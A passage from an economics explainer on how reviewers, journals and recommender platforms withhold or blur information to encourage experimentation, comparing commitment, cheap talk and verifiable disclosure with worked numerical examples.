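The vague message has to produce a belief of exactly p̄. At a lower belief, the next customer would refuse to buy. If the belief were higher, more of the optimistic senders would be using the message than the sale requires, and the most optimistic could report exactly without losing the sale.

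The band also has to lie right next to the cutoff. Suppose that under the rule in the example, a customer with a private belief of 0.35 recommends the product. She is 0.05 below the cutoff, so someone above it has to balance her. A customer at 0.45 can do this with an accuracy loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. A customer at 0.9 is ten times as far above the cutoff, so she would have to be vague only a tenth of the time. But each vague review would then lose 0.5², or 0.25, in accuracy. The average loss would be 0.025, ten times the loss from using the customer at 0.45.

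The same reasoning explains why the band stops at 0.315, although customers down to 0.308 would like the next customer to buy. Under the best rule, a customer at 0.31 ends sales. Recommending would be worth 0.0019 to her, but it would lose about 0.0077 through lower accuracy elsewhere, because she is 0.09 below the cutoff and each unit of balance at the top of the band means a loss of 0.085.

Bénabou and Vellodi prove the result for three customers and give two equations that fix the band. In the notation used here, they are

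average private belief between l and r = p̄,

V*(r) / V*(p̄) = (r − l) / (p̄ − l).

The second equation means that the points (l, 0), (p̄, V*(p̄)) and (r, V*(r)) lie on a straight line. Rearranging Smirnov and Starkov's condition for the infinite chain gives the same equation, except that V* now covers all later customers.

In the market with normally distributed utilities and a starting belief of 0.5, the solution is l = 0.292 and r = 0.371. About 12% of first customers send the vague message. The band is almost the same as the range of the weakest recommendation in the finest cheap-talk equilibrium, which ran from 0.291 to 0.372. With commitment, however, everyone above the band reports exactly. (The straight-line equation requires a payoff that is linear in b, so it doesn't apply to the uniform example, where it would give a band from 0.3 to 0.5.)

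Smirnov and Starkov's summary of the rule, that it is truthful about extreme experiences and vague about moderate ones, fits only when the public belief is close to the cutoff. If the first customer in the normal market starts with a belief of 1/3, she is vague after utilities between about 0.5 and 2.5, which are moderate. If she starts at 0.8, only a terrible experience can bring her private belief down to the band, and she is vague after utilities between about −10.6 and −8.8, far below the average of 0 that even a bad product gives. Smirnov and Starkov treat a missing review as the vague message and connect their theorem to surveys in which people say they mostly review very good or very bad purchases, but the theorem doesn't predict that pattern for a product with a good reputation.

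### How much the rule is worth

The next table compares the best rule with truth-telling and cheap talk in the uniform example. If the first customer could make the purchase decision herself and tell everyone the truth, her average payoff would be 0.2450, so no rule can do better.

| How customers report | Private beliefs that lead to a purchase | Payoff before the cost of vagueness | Cost of vagueness | Average payoff |
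|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule with commitment | above 0.315 | 0.2449 | 0.0004 | 0.2445 |
| Cheap talk, three buying messages | above 0.313 | 0.2449 | 0.0030 | 0.2419 |
| Enforced truth-telling | above 0.400 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| Cheap talk, two buying messages | above 0.328 | 0.2446 | 0.0063 | 0.2383 |

Some noise is therefore better than the truth, but too much is worse. Smirnov and Starkov point out that cheap talk can also lead to too many trials. This happens here with three buying messages, but the effect is tiny. Nearly all of the difference between the best rule and cheap talk comes from vagueness at high private beliefs, where being vague persuades nobody to buy.

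The best rule improves on truth-telling but makes the second customer worse off. His average gain is 0.0036 lower than under truth-telling, while the third customer's is 0.0081 higher.

The best rule never does worse than truth-telling or cheap talk, because a customer who can commit could copy either. The order of the other three depends on the example. If the loss from inaccurate beliefs is five times as large, at 5(m − b)², the best rule gives 0.2435 and truth-telling still gives 0.2400, but the finest cheap-talk equilibrium gives only 0.2367. Customers who couldn't commit to the best rule would then be better off if someone forced them to tell the truth.

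The order in the normal market is the same as in the table. Truth-telling gives the second and third customers a combined gain of 1.138, compared with 1.137 with two recommendations and 1.143 with five. The best rule adds about 0.006 to truth-telling, and the finest cheap-talk equilibrium achieves more than four fifths of that improvement.

### Why senders would break the rule

The best rule uses a vague message for a band of values and exact reports directly above it. This arrangement already failed under cheap talk. In the uniform example, every sender in the band with a value above about 0.443 would rather claim to be just past the band's upper end, and without those senders the vague message would no longer persuade anyone to buy.

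Customers just below the band, between 0.308 and 0.315, would also break the rule. It requires them to end sales, but they would rather send the vague message.

Smirnov and Starkov concluded in their 2020 draft that truth-telling is neither the best norm nor an equilibrium without commitment. The best norm isn't an equilibrium either, and strangers who each write one review can do little to enforce it. Editors of a scientific journal are in a better position because they can announce a publication policy before any results arrive.

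### Withholding weak research findings

Smirnov and Starkov apply their theorem to a series of researchers who decide in turn whether to work on a broad question, such as what dark matter is. Each starts a project only if she expects to find something. A weak negative result might put off the next researcher even though another attempt would be worthwhile for the field. They argue for publishing strong negative results but not weak ones.

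Their theorem doesn't support withholding only negative results, however. Suppose that a journal in the uniform example suppressed results that led to beliefs between 0.315 and 0.4 and published everything else. Researchers who knew of an unpublished study would infer an average belief of 0.357 and give up on the topic. To keep them working, the journal would also have to suppress weakly positive results, up to 0.485. (Silence is less discouraging if colleagues can't tell whether anyone did a study.)

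Selective publication also misleads anyone who takes published results at face value. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, prove that published estimates are unbiased for every possible true effect only if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the estimate. Suppose a journal publishes only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect is one standard error. The average published estimate is then about 2.45 standard errors, more than twice the true effect. The researchers in Smirnov and Starkov's model avoid this mistake because they know the rule and apply Bayes' theorem. In practice, someone who averages the published studies on a treatment may not know which results are missing. *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, a 2017 paper, similarly concludes that selective publication can be justified in a simple model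 when policymakers read few studies, but that anyone who draws inferences from those studies has to correct for the selection.

Another objection is that researchers will repeat work that has already failed. Smirnov and Starkov concede that this may happen in the short term, but expect stronger findings in the long run. In their model, another trial is useful because a single noisy result rarely settles the question, and the model already counts the trial's cost to the researcher. But the model has only one researcher at a time, and a researcher who avoids the topic does nothing else that helps anyone. If several groups unknowingly repeat the same failed study at once, each repetition teaches the field less than the last.

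The next researcher might also have spent the time on something more useful. In the uniform example, the first researcher wants a trial below the cutoff because later researchers gain 0.1 from it. If the next researcher's alternative project would benefit others by the same 0.1, the first researcher has no reason to mislead her.

Frankel and Kasy's recommendation looks similar to Smirnov and Starkov's, since both involve publishing extreme findings and withholding some moderate ones. In Frankel and Kasy's basic model, a study gives an estimate X with standard error S, and the public uses it to choose a policy, such as a tax rate. Publication has a cost, a, because it draws attention away from other studies.

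 If the public starts with a normal prior belief with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and its loss is the squared distance from the ideal policy, the journal should publish when

|X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²)·√a.

A result that leaves the policy unchanged isn't worth the attention. With S = σ₀ = 1 and a = 0.25, for example, the estimate has to be at least 1 away from the prior mean.

Frankel and Kasy would publish every result if attention were unlimited, but Smirnov and Starkov would still withhold some. In the American Economic Association's summary of his paper with Kasy, Frankel recommends highlighting surprising studies only if the ideal of publishing all data is out of reach. In the uniform example, a result that lowers the belief in a topic to 0.35 would save the next researcher an expected loss of 0.05. On Frankel and Kasy's reasoning, it is worth publishing if the attention it takes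 up is worth less than that. Smirnov and Starkov would withhold it because it would stop her from producing information for others.

Frankel and Kasy also study a version with two periods, in which new evidence arrives before the public makes a second decision. Publishing a precise null result can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the first decision, because it keeps people from overreacting to noise in the later evidence. In their model that evidence arrives whatever the journal does, whereas in Smirnov and Starkov's it arrives only if the next researcher continues. The case for withholding a weak negative result therefore depends on whether publishing it would stop research on the topic. If other groups would continue anyway, publishing it helps them interpret what they find.

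The publication rule may itself be why researchers give up so easily. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) extends Frankel and Kasy's approach to researchers who choose their study designs by weighing the value of publication against the cost of the research. If journals reject null results, researchers have less career incentive to take on a project that may produce one. Suppose the next researcher in the uniform example received credit worth 0.1 to her for completing a study, whatever it found. She would then work on the topic at any belief above 0.3, and journals could publish every result exactly. Not counting the credit, the average payoff would be 0.2450, slightly more than under the best withholding rule.

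Registered Reports, which Frankel and Kasy mention as a proposed reform, work roughly this way. A journal accepts a study based on its analysis plan, before anyone has collected the data, and publishes the result whatever it is. This rewards researchers for running the study and removes the selection that biases published estimates. Where journals can do this, they have little reason to withhold weak findings.

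Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, discusses separate journals for null results and a publication system whose parts serve different purposes. Such a system could show surprising findings to policymakers and keep the full record for specialists. It would fit Frankel and Kasy's argument but undermine Smirnov and Starkov's, because the next researcher on a topic would look up the null results.

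### A selective diary

Smirnov and Starkov's other application involves one person, who wants to take up running but doesn't know whether she can keep it up. She is present-biased, meaning she gives extra weight to immediate costs and pleasures whenever she has to act. They suggest that she keep a diary that records very good and very bad experiences accurately but leaves out mildly discouraging ones. Reading about those might later make her give up when she would now want herself to continue.

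Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, describe the underlying conflict. Suppose an effort costs a person 1 on the day she makes it and brings 4 the next day if it succeeds, and that she always gives everything after the current day half weight. On the day itself, she makes the effort only if the chance of success is above 1/2. The day before, she gives the cost and the benefit equal weight, so she wants to make the effort at any chance above 1/4. If the chance is between 1/4 and 1/2, her earlier self has a reason to keep her later self optimistic.

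A person in this position may even prefer not to know how much a pleasure will harm her later. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a case where she can find out for free. In some equilibria she stops learning before she knows the answer, and in all of these she is better off at every date than if she learned everything.

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) works out the best warning for such a person. In its example, he has two chances to consume something that gives him a pleasure of 1 and later, with probability θ, a harm of 3. He gives the future half the weight of the present. At each chance, he consumes if θ is below 2/3. At the start, however, he prefers consuming both times to never consuming only if θ is below 1/2.

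If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, telling him the exact risk gives him an average payoff of 0.333. Warning him only when θ is above 1/2 gives him 0.375. The warning implies an average risk of 0.75, which is enough to make him abstain even when the risk is between 1/2 and 2/3, where the exact figure would not have stopped him.

A stronger present bias makes the warning harder to believe. If he gives the future a weight of only 0.4, he abstains only if the average risk is at least 0.833. He would ideally want a warning whenever θ is above 0.583, but the average risk after that warning would be only 0.792. The best warning that works starts at 0.667 and leaves him indifferent, as the vague review leaves the next buyer. People with risks between 0.583 and 0.667 get no warning and harm themselves by not abstaining.

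This supports the idea that a vague record can help against present bias, but not the whole case for the diary. The person in Mariotti and colleagues' model learns nothing by consuming, so nobody is trying to keep an experiment going. Their warning also groups the most extreme risks with moderate ones, because someone who abstains has no use for the details, whereas the runner will combine them with later experiences. The diary also has the same problem as the journal that suppresses only negative results. If she leaves a page blank only after a mildly discouraging run, she will know what a blank page means, so she would have to leave out some mildly encouraging runs as well.

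The sender might not keep to such a rule when she writes. Bénabou and Tirole model memory without this kind of commitment, as a game between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self can try to forget bad news. The later self knows this, so she discounts her good memories because she can't be sure that nothing bad happened as well. Several equilibria may exist, from complete honesty to systematic denial, and a person can end up in denial even when honesty would be better for her.

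Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who made it a rule to write down at once any fact that contradicted his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. This is a commitment to the truth, which is second best in theory. But it is easier to check than a rule about which middling days to leave out, and it can be better than what people do without a commitment, as in the uniform example with more harmful errors.

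## If the sender can stay silent but cannot lie

A reviewer who can't commit to a rule may still be unable to lie, for example because a website checks what she writes or because readers believe only photographs. She can still say nothing. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, and it is the main subject of Bénabou and Vellodi's article.

Their market has the same three customers, who are selfish when they buy and altruistic when they write reviews. But a customer who has bought the product gets a chance to report only with probability α. Otherwise she can't report, perhaps because writing a review would take too much time. If she gets the chance, she either reveals her experience exactly or stays silent. Readers can't tell whether a silent customer chose to be silent.

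### Which experiences she hides

The second customer also gets a chance to report with probability α. She wants the third to make the right choice, so she reports whenever she can. If she can't, the third customer has the same belief as the second had and therefore also buys. If the first customer's silence leaves the second with a belief m of at least p̄, the first customer's payoff from silence is

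W(m | b) = (2 − α)·[bH + (1 − b)L − c] + α·[b(H − c)·P_H(m) − (1 − b)(c − L)·P_L(m)].

The first bracket is the expected gain from a purchase without further news. The second customer always makes such a purchase, and the third makes one with probability 1 − α. The second bracket is the third customer's expected gain when she can read the second customer's report. When α is 1, W equals V, the payoff in the original market.

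A first customer with a private belief above the cutoff has no reason to hide it. If silence would end sales, she prefers to report because she wants the second customer to buy. Otherwise, reporting still helps by giving the second customer the correct belief.

If a first customer whose belief b is below the cutoff p̄ reports it, sales end and her payoff is 0. If she stays silent and silence leads to a purchase, her payoff is W, which rises linearly with b. At the cutoff, the second customer breaks even and the third gains from the trial, so W is positive. At b = 0, every purchase is a loss, so W is negative. She is therefore indifferent between reporting and silence at exactly one belief q between 0 and p̄.

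Bénabou and Vellodi's Theorem 1 covers this case. In every equilibrium where silence leads the second customer to make a purchase that an honest report would have prevented, the first customer stays silent when their private belief is at least q but below p̄, and reports it otherwise.

If 90% of customers can report in the market with H = 3, L = 0, c = 1, σ = 4 and a starting belief of 0.5, the first customer stays silent when her private belief is between 0.307 and 0.333. After silence, the second customer's belief is 0.454. The customer whose private belief was 0.321 after a utility of −2.5 therefore stays silent. She expects her silence to make the second customer lose 0.038 and the third gain 0.111, so it is worth about 0.073 to her.

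Bénabou and Vellodi call this pattern "polarized" because customers always report the most extreme experiences, but customers can report ordinary ones too. In the example, the first customer hides only utilities between about −2.8 and −2.2, so she reports an average experience with either a good or a bad product.

### Why silence can still sell

Silence lowers the second customer's belief, because customers who choose it have private beliefs below the cutoff. The drop is limited because other silent customers had no chance to report, and their experiences are no worse than average. In the example, 10% of first customers can't report and another 3.5% choose not to. Their average private beliefs are 0.5 and 0.32 respectively, or 0.454 overall. This is below the starting belief but well above 1/3, so the second customer buys.

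If every customer could report, everyone above the cutoff would do so. The second customer would then know that a silent customer was below it, and she would refuse to buy. The outcome would be the same as under full honesty. In their 2024 working paper, Bénabou and Vellodi note that this also happens if some customers can't report but readers can see which ones.

This resembles unraveling, a classic result about sellers. Suppose that a seller always wants buyers to be as optimistic as possible and can prove what she knows. Among the sellers who stay silent, the one with the best news would do better to reveal it. The same is then true of the seller with the next-best news, and so on, until only the seller with the worst news has nothing to gain from speaking. The argument fails if some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there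 are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with sufficiently bad news can then pass for uninformed ones.

But the seller and the reviewer hide different information. With the numbers above, a seller who could report 90% of the time would hide every belief below 0.341, including the worst. The reviewer reports the worst experiences because she doesn't want anyone to buy a product that is almost certainly bad.

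### How hiding depends on the starting belief

Hiding works only if two conditions hold. First, silence must leave the second customer with a belief of at least p̄, or she won't buy. Bénabou and Vellodi call this the belief constraint. Second, the customer at q must be willing to hide what she knows, even though silence makes the second customer too optimistic and so leads the third to make mistakes. This is the incentive constraint. Their Theorem 2 describes how the two constraints vary with the starting belief p.

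With α = 0.9, the example gives these results:

| Starting belief | Private beliefs that she hides | Second customer's belief after silence | Share hiding, among first customers who can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | none | below 1/3, no purchase | – |
| 0.35 | 0.297 to 0.333 | 0.335 | 8.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.299 to 0.333 | 0.366 | 7.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.307 to 0.333 | 0.454 | 3.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.320 to 0.333 | 0.578 | 1.0% |
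| 0.80 | 0.3326 to 0.3333 | 0.800 | almost none |

At high starting beliefs, the incentive constraint limits hiding. If the second customer starts with a belief of 0.8 and can report, the third will buy a good product 99.9% of the time and a bad one 99.2% of the time. The second customer's trial hardly changes the third's decision, so it isn't worth even a small expected loss to the second. The published theorem shows that the hidden range shrinks towards nothing as the starting belief approaches 1, but some hiding remains at every belief below 1. This corrects the 2024 working paper, which stated that hiding stops completely above some starting belief.

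Close to the cutoff, the belief constraint becomes the binding one. Customers who can't report have an average private belief of p, so if p is only slightly above p̄, they can offset only a little bad news. According to the published theorem, the hidden range narrows gradually here too, and with a starting belief of 0.34 the first customer hides only private beliefs from 0.308 upwards. This keeps the second customer's belief after silence at exactly 1/3.

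The proof omits customers just below 0.308. If silence leads to a purchase, those between 0.297 and 0.308 also prefer silence to a report that ends sales. But if they stay silent too, the second customer's belief after silence falls to 0.329 and she refuses to buy, so the rule in the theorem is not an equilibrium. In the example, hiding stops abruptly once the starting belief falls below about 0.347.

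Hiding therefore still disappears near the cutoff and near certainty, although near the cutoff it disappears more suddenly than in the theorem. In the classic seller model with uninformed sellers, by contrast, some bad news stays hidden whatever buyers initially believe. A seller with bad news always wants buyers to be more optimistic, whereas a reviewer wants this only if another trial is worth running.

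### Paying people to leave reviews

Theorem 3 holds the starting belief fixed and varies α. The hidden range first widens as α rises and then narrows.

When α is low, the second customer will probably be unable to report what she learns. The first customer then has little reason to encourage a trial at a loss, especially since the third customer will probably also buy without further news. When α is very high, so few customers are unable to report that silence no longer persuades anyone to buy.

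| Customers who can report | Private beliefs that the first customer hides | First customers who leave a review | Cases in which the second customer buys although the first's private belief is below 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.331 to 0.333 | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 0.322 to 0.333 | 49.1% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 0.307 to 0.333 | 86.5% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 0.292 to 0.333 | 93.2% | 6.0% |

With the starting belief of 0.5 used here, the range is widest when about 99.3% of customers can report. Above that, silence no longer leads to any sales. With a starting belief of 0.35, the turning point is at about 91%. In the theorem, the range instead narrows gradually above the turning point, but this result relies on the same faulty step.

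In the theorem, the range of experiences that customers hide grows and then shrinks, so the range they are willing to report shrinks and then grows. Bénabou and Vellodi describe disclosure as "hump-shaped" in their conclusion, but that term fits the hidden range, not the reported one.

The theorem also concerns the width of the range of experiences that customers hide, not the number of reviews or purchases. Bénabou and Vellodi interpret α as the share of customers who find it easy enough to write a review, and warn that a subsidy which raises α could reduce disclosure. In the example, raising α from 10% to 50% makes customers hide slightly more kinds of experience, but it also produces almost five times as many reviews and reduces the number of second customers who buy when the first customer's experience was discouraging. At low α, most of those purchases happen because the first customer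 couldn't warn anyone, not because she chose to stay silent.

Their warning that a subsidy could reduce experimentation applies only above the turning point, and current conditions seem far below it. They cite surveys in which only about 10% of consumers regularly leave reviews. At that level, a subsidy in the model would bring in many more reviews and cause very little extra hiding.

If a website paid more than the cost of writing a review, every customer who could report would do so whatever her experience, because customers in the model put their own payoff before everyone else's and silence would lose them the money. The subsidy therefore has the effect in Theorem 3 only if it makes reviewing possible without making it profitable.

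### When customers have different tastes

So far, the second customer has had no strict reason to be precise. In their online appendix, Bénabou and Vellodi multiply each customer's utility from the product by a factor that she knows before deciding whether to buy. The factor averages 1 and can be any positive number. Someone who badly needs the product will buy it even if she thinks it is unlikely to be good, while someone with little use for it will buy it only if she is almost certain that it is good.

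Every change in the third customer's belief now matters for some possible taste. Suppose the second customer's private belief is 0.6 and the personal factor follows an exponential distribution. If the third customer also believes 0.6, her expected gain is 1.033. It falls to 1.013 if she believes 0.9, because she sometimes buys when she shouldn't, and to 1.000 if she believes 0.4, because she sometimes misses a good purchase. Without differences in taste, all three beliefs would give her 0.8. The second customer is therefore strictly better off telling the truth, even when differences in taste are very small.

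Tastes also change the first customer's problem. At any public belief, some possible second customer is close to indifferent, and persuading her to buy would produce information while leaving her almost no worse off. A slight exaggeration reduces accuracy only slightly. The first customer would therefore like the second to be slightly too optimistic at every private belief, not only at beliefs just below a single cutoff. This is closer to the constant upward bias in Crawford and Sobel's model.

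Because the sender can't lie, she can make the second customer more optimistic than she is herself only by hiding beliefs lower than the one silence conveys. She still reports very good and very bad experiences, and silence still lowers the public belief from its starting point. Bénabou and Vellodi place some of the hidden beliefs just below the starting belief, which is too high, because a sender whose belief lies between the starting belief and the one silence conveys would do better to report it.

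### Silence, commitment and cheap talk compared

The next table uses the earlier market with a single cutoff and a starting belief of 0.5. In the last two rows, everyone can send a message.

| How the first customer communicates | Low private beliefs | Private beliefs around the cutoff | High private beliefs | Second customer's belief after the middle message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or silence, α = 0.9 | exact below 0.307 | silence from 0.307 to 0.333 | exact above 0.333 | 0.454 |
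| Commitment | exact below 0.292 | one vague message from 0.292 to 0.371 | exact above 0.371 | 0.333 |
| Cheap talk, five recommendations | "do not buy" below 0.291 | weakest recommendation from 0.291 to 0.372 | four more vague recommendations | 0.333 |

Noise spreads to higher beliefs only under cheap talk. In that case, a customer with a private belief of 0.37 can't report it exactly because customers with slightly lower beliefs would copy her report. If reports are verifiable, nobody can copy her, so every customer above the cutoff can report precisely.

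Smirnov and Starkov remark that verifiable disclosure produces outcomes very similar to those under commitment. In both cases, reports are exact on either side of a vague middle, but the vague message is credible for different reasons. Under commitment, customers slightly above the cutoff report less precisely to keep the market open. When reports are verifiable and nobody can commit, these customers prefer to reveal what they know, so silence is credible only because some customers can't report.

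For this reason, the vague range remains under commitment even if everyone can report or the starting belief is very close to the cutoff. A customer who can't lie but can commit would do best to promise silence about private beliefs from 0.292 to 0.371.

Ruling out lies can make customers worse off. If everyone can report and nobody can lie or commit, the result is full honesty. In this market, that is slightly worse for the second and third customers together than cheap talk with five recommendations.

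### Whether reviews are evidence or talk

Bénabou and Vellodi argue that online reviews are closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk. Most buyers write nothing, so a model of reviews should give them that option. Websites mark reviews by verified purchasers, use software to find fake reviews and take legal action against companies that sell them. Sellers can ask for false criticism to be removed. Reviewers often include photographs, videos or specific facts, and other customers can mark a review as helpful or report it as fake. Bénabou and Vellodi also cite experiments in which many people avoid lying even when lying would benefit them.

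They concede that fake and biased reviews still get through, so they also analyse cheap talk. Most of the safeguards are also better at catching invented experiences than exaggerated ones. A "verified purchase" label shows that the reviewer bought the product, but not that she liked it as much as she says. In the example, the customer with a private belief of 0.321 only has to sound like someone with a belief of 1/3. A website would struggle to detect such a small exaggeration, and a reviewer might not even think of it as a lie.

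A reviewer may also be truthful but vague, for example by writing that a product is "somewhere between poor and decent". In the 2024 working paper, Bénabou and Vellodi let customers report any range that contains their true experience, and the results don't change. Customers above the cutoff still report exactly, so readers who see an unexpectedly vague report assume the customer is below the cutoff and don't buy.

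That argument assumes that receivers are sceptical of silence, as does the claim that silence stops persuading them when everyone can report. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game where senders could reveal or withhold information. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

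If the second customer ignored silence and kept her starting belief of 0.5, the first customer would still stay silent at private beliefs from 0.310 to 0.333, even when everyone could report.

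## If one lasting adviser speaks to every receiver

Every sender so far has had one experience, written at most one message and left. Whatever she withheld was lost, because nobody else knew it. A website that collects all customers' experiences and advises each new customer can hide a discouraging result from one customer and still use it to advise the next. Research on incentivized exploration began with advisers of this kind.

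### A planner who remembers everything

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, studied people who arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option has a fixed reward that nobody knows at first, and one trial reveals it completely. People know their place in line, but not what their predecessors chose or received. A planner sees everyone's choices and rewards, recommends an option to each person and aims to maximize the average reward. She commits in advance to a rule for making recommendations, and everyone knows the rule.

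One of their cases is the navigation app Waze, which needs drivers on every road to measure how fast traffic is moving there. Its president admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver along a route because it has no information about that route.

In their numerical example, the first option's reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and the second's anything from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first person takes the first option. If everyone could see her reward, the second person would try the other option only if her reward was below 0, which has a probability of one sixth. If it was 0.5, for instance, every later person would also take the first option, although the second has a 45% chance of being better.

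The planner can do better by hiding the first reward. She tells the second person to try the second option whenever the first reward was below 1. When he hears this, he infers that the first reward was between −1 and 1, which makes it 0 on average. The second option is also worth 0 on average, so he is willing to try it.

The third person hears "take the second option" in two situations. Either the second person has tried it and found it better, or the first reward was above 1 and the planner now wants the third person to be the first to try it. He can't tell which. The planner can therefore use the good news in one situation to make up for the expected loss in the other. If x is the highest first reward at which one person explores, the highest one for the next person, y, satisfies

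(y² − x²)/12 = (216 − (5 − x)³)/360.

The left side is the next person's expected loss from being the first to try the second option. The right side is his expected gain from hearing that someone else has already found it better. Starting from x = 1, the equation gives these results:

| Person | First rewards at which this person explores | Probability of exploring | Chance that "take the second option" means a first trial |
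|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24.4% | 59% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18.4% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 14.8% | 34% |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9.1% | 23% |

(The article gives the third person a limit of 3.23 and has the fourth finish the exploration. Its calculation leaves out the one-half chance that the second option turned out worse, in which case the third person never hears the recommendation.)

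From the seventh person on, everyone gets the better option, which is worth 2.6 on average. With public results, the long-run average would be 2.25, and with no information it would be 2. Kremer and colleagues prove more generally that however long the line is, the number of people who might have to explore is bounded. The average loss from having to persuade people therefore shrinks toward zero as the line grows.

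The planner starts with low first rewards because people lose least by exploring when the first option is poor, and later people gain most from an early discovery in those cases. If the line is short, she never explores after very high first rewards. With 100 people, for example, she stops at a first reward of about 4.07, because the chance of finding something better no longer justifies the expected loss to one person.

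The planner's task is easier if people don't know their exact place in line. Suppose persons two to six know only that they are among those five. The planner can then get the second person to explore whatever reward the first person got. The second person loses 2 on average, but the other four gain 0.6 each, so someone who could be any of the five expects to gain by following her advice. Drivers who know only that they are travelling during rush hour are in a similar position.

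### Mixing unwarranted recommendations with warranted ones

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, asked how a platform can get people to try a new product, such as a film, that looks unattractive. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer and a bad one 0, and watching it costs c in time or money. The platform may receive news that proves the film is good. It recommends a proven film to everyone, and may also recommend an unproven one to some people. They call recommendations of unproven films "spam".

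Suppose a film is good with probability 0.4 and watching it costs 0.5, so nobody would watch it without further information. Before release, the platform's research identifies 10% of good films and never mistakes a bad film for a good one. Out of 1,000 such films, it identifies 40 as good. Of the other 960, 360 are also good, so the platform believes that a film it hasn't identified as good is good with probability 0.375.

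The platform can recommend each unproven film to one sixth of its users. A typical user then gets 40 warranted recommendations, all for good films, and 160 unwarranted ones, of which 60 are for good films. A recommended film is therefore good with probability exactly 0.5 (100 out of 200), and people watch it although four fifths of the recommendations are unwarranted.

If p₀ is the starting belief and q is the platform's belief when it has no news, the largest share of users to whom it can recommend an unproven film is

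(1 − c)(p₀ − q) / ((1 − p₀)(c − q)),

as long as q and p₀ are both below c. The share depends on p₀ − q because the platform's belief without news falls further below the starting belief as news becomes more likely to have arrived. The more likely users think it is that the platform has good news, the more unwarranted recommendations it can hide among the warranted ones.

In the example, someone who watches an unproven film expects to lose 0.125. If the film is good, the chance that the platform finds out equals the share of users who watched it. If later viewers' gains count for 90% of current ones, each additional viewer is worth 0.9 × 0.375 × 0.5, or 0.169, to them. This exceeds the viewer's expected loss, so the platform would like everyone to watch. But if it recommended the film to everyone, the recommendation would carry no information, users would return to their starting belief of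 0.4, and nobody would watch. To be believed, the platform has to commit to recommending an unproven film to no more than one sixth of users.

In the full model, users arrive continuously and news can come at any time. The platform can make almost no unwarranted recommendations just after the release, because nobody would believe it already had news. In one of Che and Hörner's illustrations, the starting belief is 0.5 and the cost is 2/3. The platform can recommend the unproven film to 15% of users when its own belief has fallen to 0.45, and to 25% when it has fallen to 0.40. At 0.353, when the share has reached 31%, the platform stops recommending the film.

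A planner who could order people to watch would explore as much as an adviser who has to persuade them, and would stop at the same belief. With these numbers, she would reach it in about a third of the time.

The platform also needs news about the film from someone other than the users it is trying to persuade, such as its own staff or fans who would watch it anyway. Otherwise users would know that any early recommendation was unwarranted, and nobody would follow it.

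If all users can see every recommendation, the platform can't target only a few of them. Instead, it starts a public campaign at a random time, so that users can't tell whether news or chance set it off. In the same illustration, if no news arrives, the probability that a campaign ever starts is only 31%. Che and Hörner also report that the method fails completely when users' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the platform can't observe them. In that case, the platform can do no better than tell everyone the truth.

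### Why "buy" or "pass" is enough

All these planners use only two messages, while the best rule for one-time reviewers combined a vague message with many exact ones. Smirnov and Starkov attribute the difference to memory. A planner still has the information she withholds, but anything a one-time reviewer leaves out is lost.

In the market with uniform private beliefs, the second customer buys at a belief of 0.4 or more. If nobody's information were distorted, a purchase would be worth b − 0.3 to the first customer, where b is her private belief. Suppose she tells b to a website that advises the second and third customers, saying "buy" if b is at least 0.3 and "pass" otherwise. A customer who hears "buy" has a belief of 0.65 and buys.

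The website has told the second customer very little, but no information is lost, because the website itself combines both earlier customers' experiences before it advises the third. The average payoff is 0.2450, the highest possible in this market, compared with 0.2445 under the best rule for a chain of reviewers and 0.2419 in the finest cheap-talk equilibrium.

If the first customer sent the same two messages herself and then left, the third customer would inherit the vague belief of 0.65. The resulting mistakes would lower the payoff by an average of 0.0286, to 0.2164, which is below the 0.2400 from always telling the truth. A chain therefore needs more precise messages than a website does.

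The website doesn't need to commit here, because it says "buy" exactly when it wants a purchase. The first customer has no reason to mislead the website either, since it will do what she would have done. With the same starting point, two-message advice also works in longer lines. Whenever the website stops recommending a product, its belief is below the buying cutoff. If the starting belief was at or above the cutoff, the average belief when the website still says "buy" must be higher than the starting belief, so customers keep following the advice. Che and Hörner also find that the platform can do everything an all-powerful planner could if people would have tried the product anyway, and that commitment matters only when they start out unwilling, as with the film.

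This solution assumes that the website acts in the interest of its customers as a group and that they can't read each other's reviews. Real websites publish reviews, and some earn more when people buy. Che and Hörner defend the first assumption for platforms funded by subscriptions, but concede that advertising may bias a platform towards recommending too much.

### Noisy rewards and less powerful planners

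In most markets, one trial doesn't reveal an option's quality. Kremer and colleagues adapt their scheme to this case by giving the same advice to large blocks of people and treating each block's average reward as the result of a single trial. With T people, the average loss compared with always taking the better option is at most of the order of ln T / T^(1/3). *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) reduces this bound to the order of 1/√T. No planner can improve on that rate in general, even if people obey her unconditionally.

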